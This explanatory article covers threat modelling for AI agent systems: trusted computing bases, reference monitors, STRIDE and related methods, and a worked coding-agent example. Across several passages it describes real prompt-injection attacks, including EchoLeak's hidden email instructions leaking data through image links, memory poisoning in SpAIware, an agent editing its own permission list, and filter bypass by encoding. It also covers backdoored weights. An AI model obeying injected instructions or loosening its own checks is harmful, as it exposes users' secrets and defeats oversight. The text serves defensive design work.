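# Threat modelling for AI systems: trusted parts, untrusted parts and a capable adversary

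## What a threat model contains and what "trusted" means

A threat model describes what a system must protect and from which adversary. It specifies what the adversary knows, what they can access and what resources they have, and it lists the attacks the system isn't designed to stop. Engineers write one because calling a system "secure" has no definite meaning until they specify the adversary. The practice comes from military and commercial computing, and most of its vocabulary is decades older than today's AI models. People who build systems around those models have adopted almost all of it, though some terms fit the models awkwardly.

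### The elements

A threat model starts with assets, which are the things worth protecting, such as files, money or a working service. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft tells teams to identify assets before listing attacks. Its own list of assets goes well beyond databases and passwords to include the safety of users, the integrity of the instructions that reach an AI system, and the effects of what the system then does.

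A security policy is a short statement of what may and may not happen to the assets, such as "two managers must approve any transfer above a million dollars". A policy can be wrong even when every mechanism that enforces it works. On 11 September 2001, airport screeners let the hijackers' knives through because the rules then allowed short blades, so a better scanner would not have kept the knives out.

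Then there is the adversary. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* applies the word to anyone who breaks into systems on purpose, which covers thieves and blackmailers, people doing it for fun, and testers on the owner's own payroll. So the word alone settles very little, and a threat model has to give the particulars:

- the goal (to read the data, alter it, or stop others from using it);
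- the knowledge, where engineers by custom grant the adversary the whole design and withhold only the secret key (Kerckhoffs's principle);
- the access, which may be a network connection, an ordinary account, or the machine itself on a workbench;
- the resources, meaning money, skill, time and the number of attempts.

A threat model ends with its exclusions, the attacks that the designer does not claim to stop. Readers need these to know what the designer has promised.

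### One laptop, several verdicts

An example without AI shows how much each element of a threat model matters. VeraCrypt is a free disk-encryption program whose developers publish its threat model, including what it excludes, as VeraCrypt's *Security Model*. Suppose a laptop's owner has used it to encrypt the whole disk with a long random password, and a thief steals the laptop from a parked car after it has been switched off since morning. The asset is the content of the files, and the policy is that nobody without the password can read it. The thief can copy every sector of the disk and study the program's published source code but still can't read the files, so the disk is safe against this adversary.

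If the thief takes the same laptop while it is running, the key is in the computer's memory, which VeraCrypt does not encrypt. The developers exclude this case from their threat model, along with the period after shutdown before the memory has permanently lost its contents.

The thief might instead find the laptop switched off, keep it for ten minutes and put it back. This is worse for the owner than the plain theft, even though nothing is missing. VeraCrypt's *Physical Security* warns that an attacker who has handled the hardware may have added a device that records the password when the owner next types it, and advises never using VeraCrypt on that computer again.

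Changing the adversary's goal has a similar effect. Encryption does not stop an adversary who wants to damage the files rather than read them, because VeraCrypt does not check that the data are what the owner wrote. An adversary who can copy the disk twice learns which sectors changed between the copies without decrypting any of them. If the password is the name of the family dog, a thief who knows the family can guess it without any technical skill. The developers state that they cannot make users choose strong passwords.

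The program and its mathematics are the same in all these cases. The developers also treat any attack that researchers report as invalid if it disregards the threat model. This is fair so long as the list is public and precise, though it could look like an evasion.

In the list, the developers define "administrator privileges" precisely, by what an attacker can do, so an intruder who gains those powers through a software flaw counts as an administrator even without an account.

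The adversary's resources are the element of a threat model that designers most easily leave vague. Microsoft, for example, anticipated hardware attacks on its BitLocker disk encryption but overestimated the resources they required. It held that such an attack took skill and lengthy access to the machine. Hackaday's *Beating Bitlocker in 43 Seconds* (2024) recounts how a researcher known as Stacksmashing defeated the encryption in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware.

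### Trusted and trustworthy

Following a definition from the US National Security Agency, security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy. Unlike in ordinary speech, the word does not imply approval. A trustworthy component is one that will not fail. An intelligence officer who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted, because the secrecy of the keys depended on him, but he is not trustworthy. A flawless program is trustworthy but not trusted if no protection depends on its behaviour.

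The operating system on the encrypted laptop is trusted, whatever the owner thinks of it, because an attacker who controls any part of it can read the files once the owner has unlocked them. The disk is untrusted as far as secrecy goes, because the policy still holds if a thief takes it. Calling a component "trusted" means that the policy depends on it, and showing that it deserves that trust requires separate evidence. Engineers therefore try to have as few trusted components as they can.

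A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. For example, a web form passes what a stranger types to a company's server, which acts on it. The server has to check the input because the stranger may have typed anything.

### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The trusted components together make up the trusted computing base (TCB). Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, contrast this small amount of hardware and software with the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. In one of their examples, a computer can fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted store over an untrusted network. Checking the signature will expose any alteration, so the TCB includes the checking procedure and the keys but not the store or the network.

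Lampson and colleagues add that the failure of an untrusted part is not always harmless, since the store can still fail to deliver the message. They ask that the system be "fail-secure", which means that when an untrusted part fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted but must never grant access it should have refused. If the policy also requires that the message always be available, the store becomes a trusted component.

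The TCB contains data as well as code, since someone who can edit data such as the password file doesn't need to attack the code. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison include the configuration data and the password file in the TCB of a file system, alongside the kernel (the core of the operating system).

The TCB does its checking through one mechanism, which Anderson (1972) called a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing practice was to clear every user to the highest level of information in the machine, which, in the study's words, eliminated the threat from insiders "by definition". That no longer held once users had different clearances, and the commercial systems of the day had no defence against malicious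 insiders because their designers had planned only for accidents.

The reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. If a clerk's program asks to write to the payroll file and the cell holds only "read", the monitor refuses. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

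1. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch off the protection.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself. Engineers now call this property complete mediation.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

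The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the period. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the second requirement was not met. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would fix that problem but break the third requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for complete analysis. The system also failed the first requirement, since several teams had broken into it in exercises.

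Even a perfect reference monitor protects only under the assumptions Anderson listed: the system has identified its users correctly, guards and locks protect the machine, the communication lines are secure and the hardware works. These assumptions exclude some threats from the model, much as VeraCrypt's list does.

### Agents, harnesses and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, such as files, a browser or a command line. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools.

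The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, holds the credentials and carries out the tool calls. Sources define the term differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and puts the standing instructions and tool descriptions under "scaffolding". The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer around the model, which is the more useful sense for threat modelling. When a coding agent deletes a file, the model only requests the deletion and the harness carries it out, so a check can run between the two steps.

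Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Microsoft explains that it works because an AI model receives instructions and data in a single stream, whereas conventional software handles untrusted input as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and send them to an attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command.

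*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out a threat model for agents in these terms. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it. The adversary controls web pages, documents or tool outputs, and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The model is outside the TCB, a choice that needs separate justification. A model that follows an injected instruction has not yet caused a security violation, because the policy still holds if the monitor blocks the forbidden action. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted.

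### The order of the work

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who earlier worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, organised the process around four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job (Shostack, 2024, *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*).

The first question calls for a picture of the system, often a data flow diagram, with the trust boundaries marked on it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on the part it can still change easily. The second question introduces the adversary in words that people can understand without knowing security jargon. The third deliberately avoids the word "fix", since a team may reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, pass it to someone else or accept it. An exclusion in a threat model is a risk that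 somebody has accepted in writing.

Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short guide by a group of practitioners, words the fourth question differently, as whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners, but he objects that "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from long-term results. Those results can require a team to revisit its earlier answers. The 43-second demonstration did not change BitLocker, but anyone who had relied on the attack needing "lengthy access" had to go back to the second question.

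## Dividing the system into trusted and untrusted parts

Designers choose some of a system's trusted parts, but others become trusted because of how they are connected, and often nobody notices until one fails. To find them all, a team lists the system's assets and components, draws the data flows, marks the boundaries, and then works out what would happen if an attacker controlled each part.

### From the diagram to the hostile-part test

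The early steps are the same for an AI agent as for any other software. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a guide for developers, a team that has identified its assets then sketches the architecture and breaks it down as far as the underlying network and machines. In an article also called *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues use a data flow diagram for the sketch. It has symbols for running programs ("processes"), stored data, data in motion, and the people and outside services at the edges ("interactors"). A dotted line marks each trust boundary.

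Hernan and colleagues warn against diagrams in which data go into a store that nobody reads. In their sample system, a company collects sales figures in a database, and the first diagram shows no reader because the customer never mentioned one. Somebody will read those figures, so that person belongs in the threat model. Hernan and colleagues also draw everything beyond a boundary as an outsider who may do anything, since an attacker doesn't have to use the company's program.

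Microsoft advises teams to diagram an AI system as it actually runs, which may differ from the design documents. The diagram should include the steps that assemble the model's prompt from instructions, memory and retrieved text, because assumptions about trust accumulate there unnoticed.

The team then checks the provisional "trusted" and "untrusted" labels on the diagram. For each part, they suppose that an attacker controls it completely and ask whether the security policy still holds. If it doesn't, the part is trusted, even if the team labelled it untrusted. This hostile-part test follows from the definition of a trusted component.

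A hostile part can send anything over its connections and use every credential it holds, but it can't get past a barrier that another part maintains. The team therefore needs to know which network rules and permissions are actually in force. A part may need to be trusted for one clause of the policy but not for another.

Testing the parts one at a time misses failures that require several parts to be hostile. Suppose two programs independently check every outgoing message. If either fails, the other still catches the leak, so both pass as untrusted, but nothing catches the leak if both are hostile. The team therefore also needs a final test in which all the untrusted parts are hostile at once and cooperate. With nine untrusted parts, this one test covers all 512 combinations of hostile and normal parts, because a hostile part can behave normally, so all of them together can do anything that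 a few could. If the policy fails this test, at least one part has to move to the trusted side.

### A coding agent, part by part

Suppose a company keeps its source code private but lets anyone report a bug. An AI agent reads the reports and installs the packages, or ready-made software written by other people, that the code needs. It runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, and then submits a code change for a person to review.

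Under the policy, private code and credentials must not leave the company, and no change may enter the product unless a human reviewer has approved that exact change. The policy does not cover availability, because the company accepts that an attacker may stop the agent from working.

| Part | Class | Reason | What follows if the team has the class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Untrusted in this design, though engineers dispute the choice | The policy checker and the sandbox limit every action it requests | Secrecy depends on the model's behaviour, and a stranger's bug report can lead it to leak the code |
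| Bug-report text | Untrusted | Anyone can write it | The harness passes it on as the company's own instructions, and strangers direct the agent |
| Packages | Untrusted in the sandbox, trusted once they ship in the product | The sandbox confines them and the product does not | A package runs on a developer's own machine and reads whatever the developer can read |
| Package proxy | Untrusted on the diagram, trusted in fact | It can make requests to the internet | Private code leaves by a route that nobody watches |
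| Sandbox host | Trusted | It keeps the agent and the packages away from the rest of the network | Nobody hurries to patch it, and code that escapes the sandbox reaches other machines |
| Policy checker | Trusted | It decides which requests the harness carries out | Too many people can edit its rules, and one of them permits a leak |
| Credential store | Trusted | It holds the keys to the source code | An attacker takes a key and bypasses the checker |
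| Human reviewer | Trusted | The second clause depends on this person's approval | The company allows two minutes for a long change, and harmful code gets through |
| Logs | Untrusted for both clauses if they contain no secrets, trusted for investigations | No decision to allow an action depends on them | The agent can rewrite them, and investigators reconstruct the wrong events |

Some entries have two classes because the part does two jobs. A package that steals data gets nothing from an empty sandbox, but in the finished product it runs on customers' machines with no sandbox. The logs don't prevent anything, so the policy still holds if they are lost. But if the harness writes a secret key into them, everyone who can read the logs has the key, and the log store becomes part of the TCB.

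The table omits the code that assembles the prompt, but the test can classify it too. Controlling that code would give an attacker the same power as controlling the model, which this design already allows for, so the code is untrusted. But if the policy checker relied on the code's labels to tell the user's text from a stranger's, a false label could get a forbidden request approved, and the code would belong in the trusted part.

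*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives a similar list. Its TCB includes the sandboxes and checks around tools, the secret store, and the pipeline that indexes private documents. It excludes user input, outside content and tool output. The survey also puts the model's weights and standing instructions inside the TCB, yet it describes the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output needs checking. Both classifications can be right, but only for different clauses of a policy. If the checks are complete, tampered weights can't leak the source code, but they can still make the agent's answers wrong.

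### How the package proxy became trusted

The package proxy is the entry most likely to surprise the team. The company's network engineers cut the sandbox off from the internet. The tests then fail because they need packages, so a developer sets up a proxy inside the company that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. The sandbox is allowed to contact only the proxy. Each step seems to improve security, and nobody ever decides to trust the proxy with the company's source code.

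If the proxy were hostile, it could receive private code from the sandbox and send it anywhere. That would break the first clause of the policy, so the proxy must be counted as trusted. A flaw that lets a program in the sandbox choose where the proxy sends its requests would also be enough to break that clause. OpenAI reported that an internal package mirror meant to reduce outside access became its agents' main route to the internet in July 2026.

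The team can accept the result and guard the proxy as carefully as it guards the policy checker, or it can change the connections. For example, a separate job could load approved packages in advance, so that the proxy needs no outside connection.

The same kind of mistake can go unnoticed inside a boundary. In the sample system of Hernan and colleagues, one data flow runs between a program and a database that are both on the trusted side. A strict theorist would ignore that flow, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both views and would examine the more exposed flows first. But they point out that the diagram assumes the program and the database share a machine. If somebody puts the database on another machine, the flow needs the same scrutiny as traffic from outside, even though the diagram looks the same.

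### STRIDE at each boundary

The hostile-part test gives a part's class but doesn't list the ways in which an attacker might take it over or misuse it. For that, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. Each threat attacks one property that the system should have. At the boundary between the sandbox and the package proxy they look like this:

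- **Spoofing** attacks authentication. A program in the sandbox poses as a different job when it contacts the proxy.
- **Tampering** attacks integrity. Someone replaces a package in the proxy's store.
- **Repudiation** attacks the ability to prove who did what. All jobs share one account, so nobody can show which of them made a request.
- **Information disclosure** attacks confidentiality. A request carries private code out.
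- **Denial of service** attacks availability. A flood of requests fills the disk and the tests stop, which this company has chosen to accept.
- **Elevation of privilege** attacks authorisation. A program that may only download packages gains an administrator's powers.

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) calls the company's way of using the STRIDE list "STRIDE per element". Hernan and colleagues describe a scheme in which a team considers all six threats for each process, only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for each data flow and data store, and only spoofing and repudiation for each interactor.

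This still leaves a lot of work. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of a language model. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, so the scheme produces 166 questions. The researchers examined only the processes that use AI and the flows in and out of them. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which analysts using STRIDE took a long time and still missed threats.

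Several groups have adapted the list to AI. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six but broadens them, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). Jailbreaking is an elevation of privilege only if the policy relies on those refusals. The coding agent's policy doesn't, so jailbreaking the model doesn't change which requests the checker allows.

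### When every part passes its review

In *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the Troopers 2026 security conference, Schneider argued that attackers can combine steps that are each permitted, so reviewing each component separately finds nothing wrong. His main example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. The attacker sends an email containing instructions in invisible text, which nobody needs to open. When the user later asks for a summary of recent mail, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions, putting confidential text into the web address of an image. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker.

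Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability. A reviewer checking the components one by one could have approved them all, since the mail intake was authenticated, the retrieved text was filtered, access to the model was controlled and the tools were on an approved list. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, adds that STRIDE has no category for an attacker's text that stays in the system and shapes later decisions. However, he thinks STRIDE exposes the problem when reviewers apply it to the whole path of an attack.

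The objection holds for reviews that check whether each part does its own job properly. It is weaker against the hostile-part test, which concerns the policy of the whole system. If Copilot's model is hostile, it can read the mailbox and write a reply containing an address that the browser will fetch, so secrecy fails. The reviewer can find this failure without foreseeing the invisible text, but has to remember that browsers load images automatically. The test also doesn't show which step would be easiest to block. Three newer methods help with one or both of these problems.

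#### Asset-centric analysis

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), starts from the assets and records how much power an attacker could gain over each. It distinguishes eight types of AI asset, such as inputs, datasets and model parameters, and replaces the usual "can read" and "can write" with nine finer capabilities. One of these, "contribute", is the ability to add data to an asset without being able to read it. A stranger who files a bug report has this power over the coding agent's prompt, and it is enough for prompt injection.

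The team then lists the minimum control over each asset that each known attack requires, and compares it with the control an attacker could gain in the team's own system. For example, a backdoor attack on an image filter requires the attacker both to contribute to the training data and to make small changes to the images the filter later receives. A weakness in data collection that looks minor to one team may therefore enable an attack that another team thought impossible.

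A company's own coding agent, which writes Rust, is allowed to edit the project's list of packages and build the project. An attacker can combine these permitted steps by getting the agent to add one of the company's internal packages without specifying that it comes from the company's private registry. The build tool then looks in the public registry, where the attacker has published a harmful package under the same name. This breaks the assumption that a package's name identifies its supplier. A review of the build tool alone could easily miss the problem, because the tool works as intended.

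A team can reuse its record of assets whenever someone adds a new attack to the collection. But the matching step finds only attacks that somebody has already described.

#### MAESTRO's layers

MAESTRO, a framework from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents.

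In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) built the framework into a program that scans source code. They ran it on a sample agent that could run commands, change files, query a database and send notifications. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four were medium-severity threats in which data crossed a boundary unchecked. Together, these four showed that the data was not checked anywhere between the user and the database.

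This is a good illustration but weak evidence, because Leath and Huang were promoting their own program and an agent with no checks is an easy target for any method. The scanner also covers only the first three layers. Leath and Huang also argue that an agent's trust boundaries are "dynamic", because the model decides while running which ones to cross. It would be more exact to say that the boundaries stay fixed and the order of the crossings varies. For the team, this means assuming that any permitted crossing can follow any other.

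#### The five zones

Schneider's scheme divides an agent into zones for inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents. The reviewer follows an attack by tracing hostile text from one zone to the next, and asks questions specific to each crossing, such as whether unchecked output from a tool can enter the agent's permanent memory.

Dividing the system this way shows how untrusted text can affect later tasks. If the company lets its coding agent keep notes between tasks, a sentence from Monday's bug report can influence Friday's work. The division also makes groups of agents easier to judge. Schneider describes a customer-service system in which one agent talks to the public and passes requests to another that can move money. He trusts an agent's messages no more than the least trustworthy input it receives, so the second agent should treat the first agent's messages like text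 from a stranger.

He finishes with a check from the programmer Simon Willison. No session should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The coding agent fails this check because it reads private code and strangers' bug reports and can communicate with the outside through the proxy, though its designers believed it had no way to do so.

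Schneider combines several of these methods, using the zones to discover attacks, STRIDE to analyse individual components, and MAESTRO at the end to check that no layer has been missed. The asset-centric method is most useful where several teams or companies each see only part of the system. With any of these methods, the team still has to decide which parts are trusted. For a small system like the coding agent, applying the hostile-part test and then examining each zone in turn would probably find most of the important threats.

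### Why the TCB should be small, and how suppliers enlarge it

Every part added to the TCB is one more that can break the policy. Suppose each trusted part independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw. The chance that at least one part is flawed is then about 10% with five parts and about 64% with fifty. Nobody knows the true percentage, and real flaws are not independent, but the risk does grow with the number of parts. Also, people can examine a part completely only if it is small enough, which is why Anderson wanted a small reference monitor.

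The coding agent has five trusted parts, counting the proxy and the reviewer but not the finished product, plus others that those parts depend on. Suppose the policy checker is a few hundred lines long and reads incoming requests using a library maintained by one volunteer. A malicious library could make a forbidden request look harmless, so the library is trusted. Anyone who can log in to the volunteer's account is also trusted, as is the server that builds the checker. A team finds these parts by asking who or what can change each trusted part, then asking the same about every answer.

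Agent frameworks, the ready-made software many companies use to build their harness, become part of the TCB in the same way. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 such frameworks through which an attacker could run code.

Technical checks remove some suppliers from the trusted computing base (TCB), but not all. A digital signature removes the network and the package store, but the company still has to trust whoever signed the package. Comparing checksums, which are short values computed from a file's contents, shows whether today's package is identical to yesterday's, but not whether yesterday's was harmful.

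Coding agents also let an untrusted model choose packages, and therefore suppliers, while it works. Developers used to make that choice themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists package installation among the actions that attacks on coding agents can turn a model's output into. Installing a package does no harm in the sandbox. But if the agent adds one to the finished product's list of required packages, the human reviewer is the only safeguard left, and a one-line addition is easy to approve without thinking. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a person's approval specifically for changes to that list.

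An agent that uses outside tools also depends on their suppliers. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which each tool comes with a description that the model reads. Schneider warns that developers often approve a tool after reading little more than its introductory page, and that the supplier can change the description afterwards. He recommends that developers lock the description when they approve the tool.

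A company that buys a dataset or a trained model usually can't see how the supplier made it. The cautious assumption, that an attacker had full control of it beforehand, would rule out using anything the company had not built itself. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team assume less if it writes down why, citing the supplier's reputation, records of where the component came from, or wide use and study by researchers. Others can then challenge the written reason later. A good reputation is evidence that a supplier is trustworthy, but only a change in the design can take the supplier out of the TCB.

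The published methods remain weak on supply-chain risks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-specific methods to the small company's system and found that the methods offered limited support for these risks. They studied only one system and did not try MAESTRO or the five zones.

Suppliers also keep changing what they supply. Leath and Huang found that threat models go out of date as developers add tools and edit prompts, and their scanner can compare the threats before and after each code change. A hosted service can change without any edit to the customer's code, so comparing versions of that code won't show the change.

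## Deciding whether the AI model is trusted

The coding agent's model counts as untrusted because the policy checker and the sandbox limit every action it requests. If the company removed the checker and gave the model the credentials directly, the same model would become trusted, because the secrecy of the source code would then depend on what it did. Whether a model is trusted therefore depends on the system's design, and a team can't settle the question by studying the model alone. The team has to decide whether the policy may depend on the model's behaviour, and then build a system that matches the decision.

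*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security should never depend on the model's behaviour alone. It compares the model to a program on an ordinary computer, where the operating system checks the program's requests from outside, without relying on assumptions about what the program will do.

### The case for an untrusted model

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens, the short pieces of text it works with. Older software had a similar problem. If a web shop pasted a customer's name into a database command, an attacker could enter a command in the name field and the database could run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command.

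In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this repair does not work for language models. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can mark the untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside the marks, which makes attacks harder. But the marks are themselves text, and training makes the model more likely to ignore those instructions without guaranteeing that it will.

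*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat any separation of instructions from data that depends on the model. This is unproven, but the paper bases it on experience, since researchers repeatedly broke comparable defences in image-recognition models and have since done the same with language models. Even perfect separation would not stop every attack. For example, a thief could alter the account number on an invoice that a user asks an agent to pay. The invoice contains no instructions, so the agent would pay the thief while obeying only its user.

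A model's behaviour also varies between runs, because the software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. Engineers can switch this off and get the same output for the same input, but an attacker who chooses the input may still find a slightly different wording that produces the forbidden action. A component can involve some randomness and still belong in the trusted computing base (TCB). Cryptographic protocols, for example, can fail by chance, but mathematicians can show that the chance is tiny if certain problems are as hard as they believe. Nobody can give such a bound for a model when an attacker chooses its input.

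Finally, engineers have no specification to verify a model against. They can test an access table like Anderson's because each cell gives the right answer, but no document lists which actions a model should allow or refuse after every possible conversation. Better training could make models harder to mislead and more consistent between runs, but engineers would still lack that specification.

A designer who treats the model as untrusted has to do more than check its requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about whether the model has bad aims or a planted backdoor, so the protection should still hold if the company switches to a different model. The model may also attack the component that checks its requests, so every interface it can reach has to withstand hostile use, just as an operating system has to cope with any request from a malicious program.

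### Eleven attacks and five principles

The paper supports its position with eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on AI products and tools, and identifies which of five established principles each attack violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | A testing tool let the coding agent Devin open its whole file system to the internet |
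| Tamper resistance of the TCB | Attackers cannot alter the trusted parts | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own permission settings |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | 3 | Encoded text got past DeepSeek's input filtering |
| Secure information flow | Information moves only where the policy allows | 11 | Microsoft's Copilot put private emails into a link that led to the attacker |
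| Allowance for human weakness | The design expects people to misjudge and misconfigure | 2 | A web page got an agent to run a harmful command with a trick first used on people |

In the SpAIware attack, a document or web page planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac application. The application then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image. The memory was meant to hold the user's own preferences, so one malicious page could affect every later conversation.

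Amp's settings file listed the commands it could run without asking, and Amp could edit that file. An injected instruction led the model to add commands to the list, and the attacker's code then ran on the developer's machine. The permission check worked as its programmers intended, but the model it was supposed to restrict could change the list of allowed commands.

The counts are rough. For three of the attacks, the principles in the paper's descriptions differ from those in its table, and "secure information flow" is broad enough to fit almost any prompt injection. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the paper lists that blog as an author affiliation. All eleven attacks succeeded, so they can't show how often models resist such attacks.

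They are better evidence of what the products depended on. In its discussion of Copilot, the paper counts the assistant's model as part of the TCB, which agrees with the hostile-part test. The untrusted model is therefore a proposal rather than a finding about the products. The paper also says that some of its remedies don't exist yet. For an attack on ChatGPT's browsing agent, it recommends information-flow controls but calls building them for AI models an open problem.

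### Intact weights and predictable behaviour

Published threat models appear to disagree about whether the model belongs in the TCB. Dehghantanha's survey includes the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions), even though it tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places the entire agent, including its model, outside the TCB. It proposes a security layer, modelled on an operating system, that all of the agent's inputs, stored memories and tool calls must pass through.

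Separating the integrity of a model's weights from its behaviour resolves most of the conflict over whether to trust it. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces, have integrity if they match the ones the developer released. A company can check this by comparing checksums. Behaviour is what the model does with a particular input, which a checksum cannot verify.

The notation of Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, makes the difference exact. He writes the behaviour of an agent as a probability distribution:

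p_θ(a | x, e, m, h)

Here *a* is the action, θ the weights, *x* the current conversation, *e* the surroundings (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), *m* the stored memory and *h* the state of the harness. A checksum verifies only θ. An attacker can change *e* by writing a hostile web page, or *m* by planting a false memory. Either change can cause a harmful action while the weights stay as the developer released them.

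As with packages, a matching checksum doesn't show that the original was harmless. The weights may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. But malicious weights can do little if the system around them is tightly restricted. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send data anywhere by itself, whatever its weights contain.

The coding agent's policy covers only secrecy and human approval, so its trusted computing base (TCB) can exclude both the model's weights and its behaviour. Dehghantanha also lists the integrity of the agent's behaviour as an asset. Altered weights would damage that integrity directly, so his TCB has to include the weights. A company that promises its customers correct answers depends on the model's behaviour as well as its weights, whether or not that behaviour is trustworthy.

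A team can easily make the model trusted by mistake when writing the system prompt. Protecting the prompt from alteration is sensible, but a rule in it, such as "never send source code outside the company", works only if the model obeys it. If no other part of the system enforces the rule, the team has put the model's behaviour into the trusted computing base (TCB).

### Models as guards

Many harnesses use a second model to inspect incoming text or proposed actions. *AgentKernel* has one guard that looks for attempts at manipulation before text reaches the agent, and another that judges whether a doubtful action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues leave these guards out of their first list of trusted components, but in discussing limitations they include them in the TCB because the guards' decisions affect what the agent reads and does. They also concede that nobody has yet characterised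 how well the guards resist attack.

Whether a guard is trusted depends on the power it has. Suppose fixed rules first reject everything the policy forbids, and the guard can only reject more requests. A hostile guard could then stop the work but could not cause a leak, so it is untrusted for secrecy. If the guard's approval can let through a request the policy forbids, a hostile guard could approve a leak, and it belongs in the TCB. The action guard in *AgentKernel* decides cases the rules leave open, so its approval matters, though limits in the operating system still apply to whatever it approves. Zou and colleagues ask whether those limits and the fixed rules might be enough without the guard.

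A guard with a known error rate can still be worth having. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that automatic checking in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen, so roughly one in six gets through.

Adding guards to an agent stops fewer attacks than multiplying miss rates would suggest. If the agent's model and its guard each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks. Attackers can look for inputs that fool both, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which researchers built such inputs.

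### The confused deputy

An agent that holds a user's authority has the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models. Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he describes as nearly true.

Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let all its customers run a compiler (a program that translates source code). A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

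According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there.

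Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

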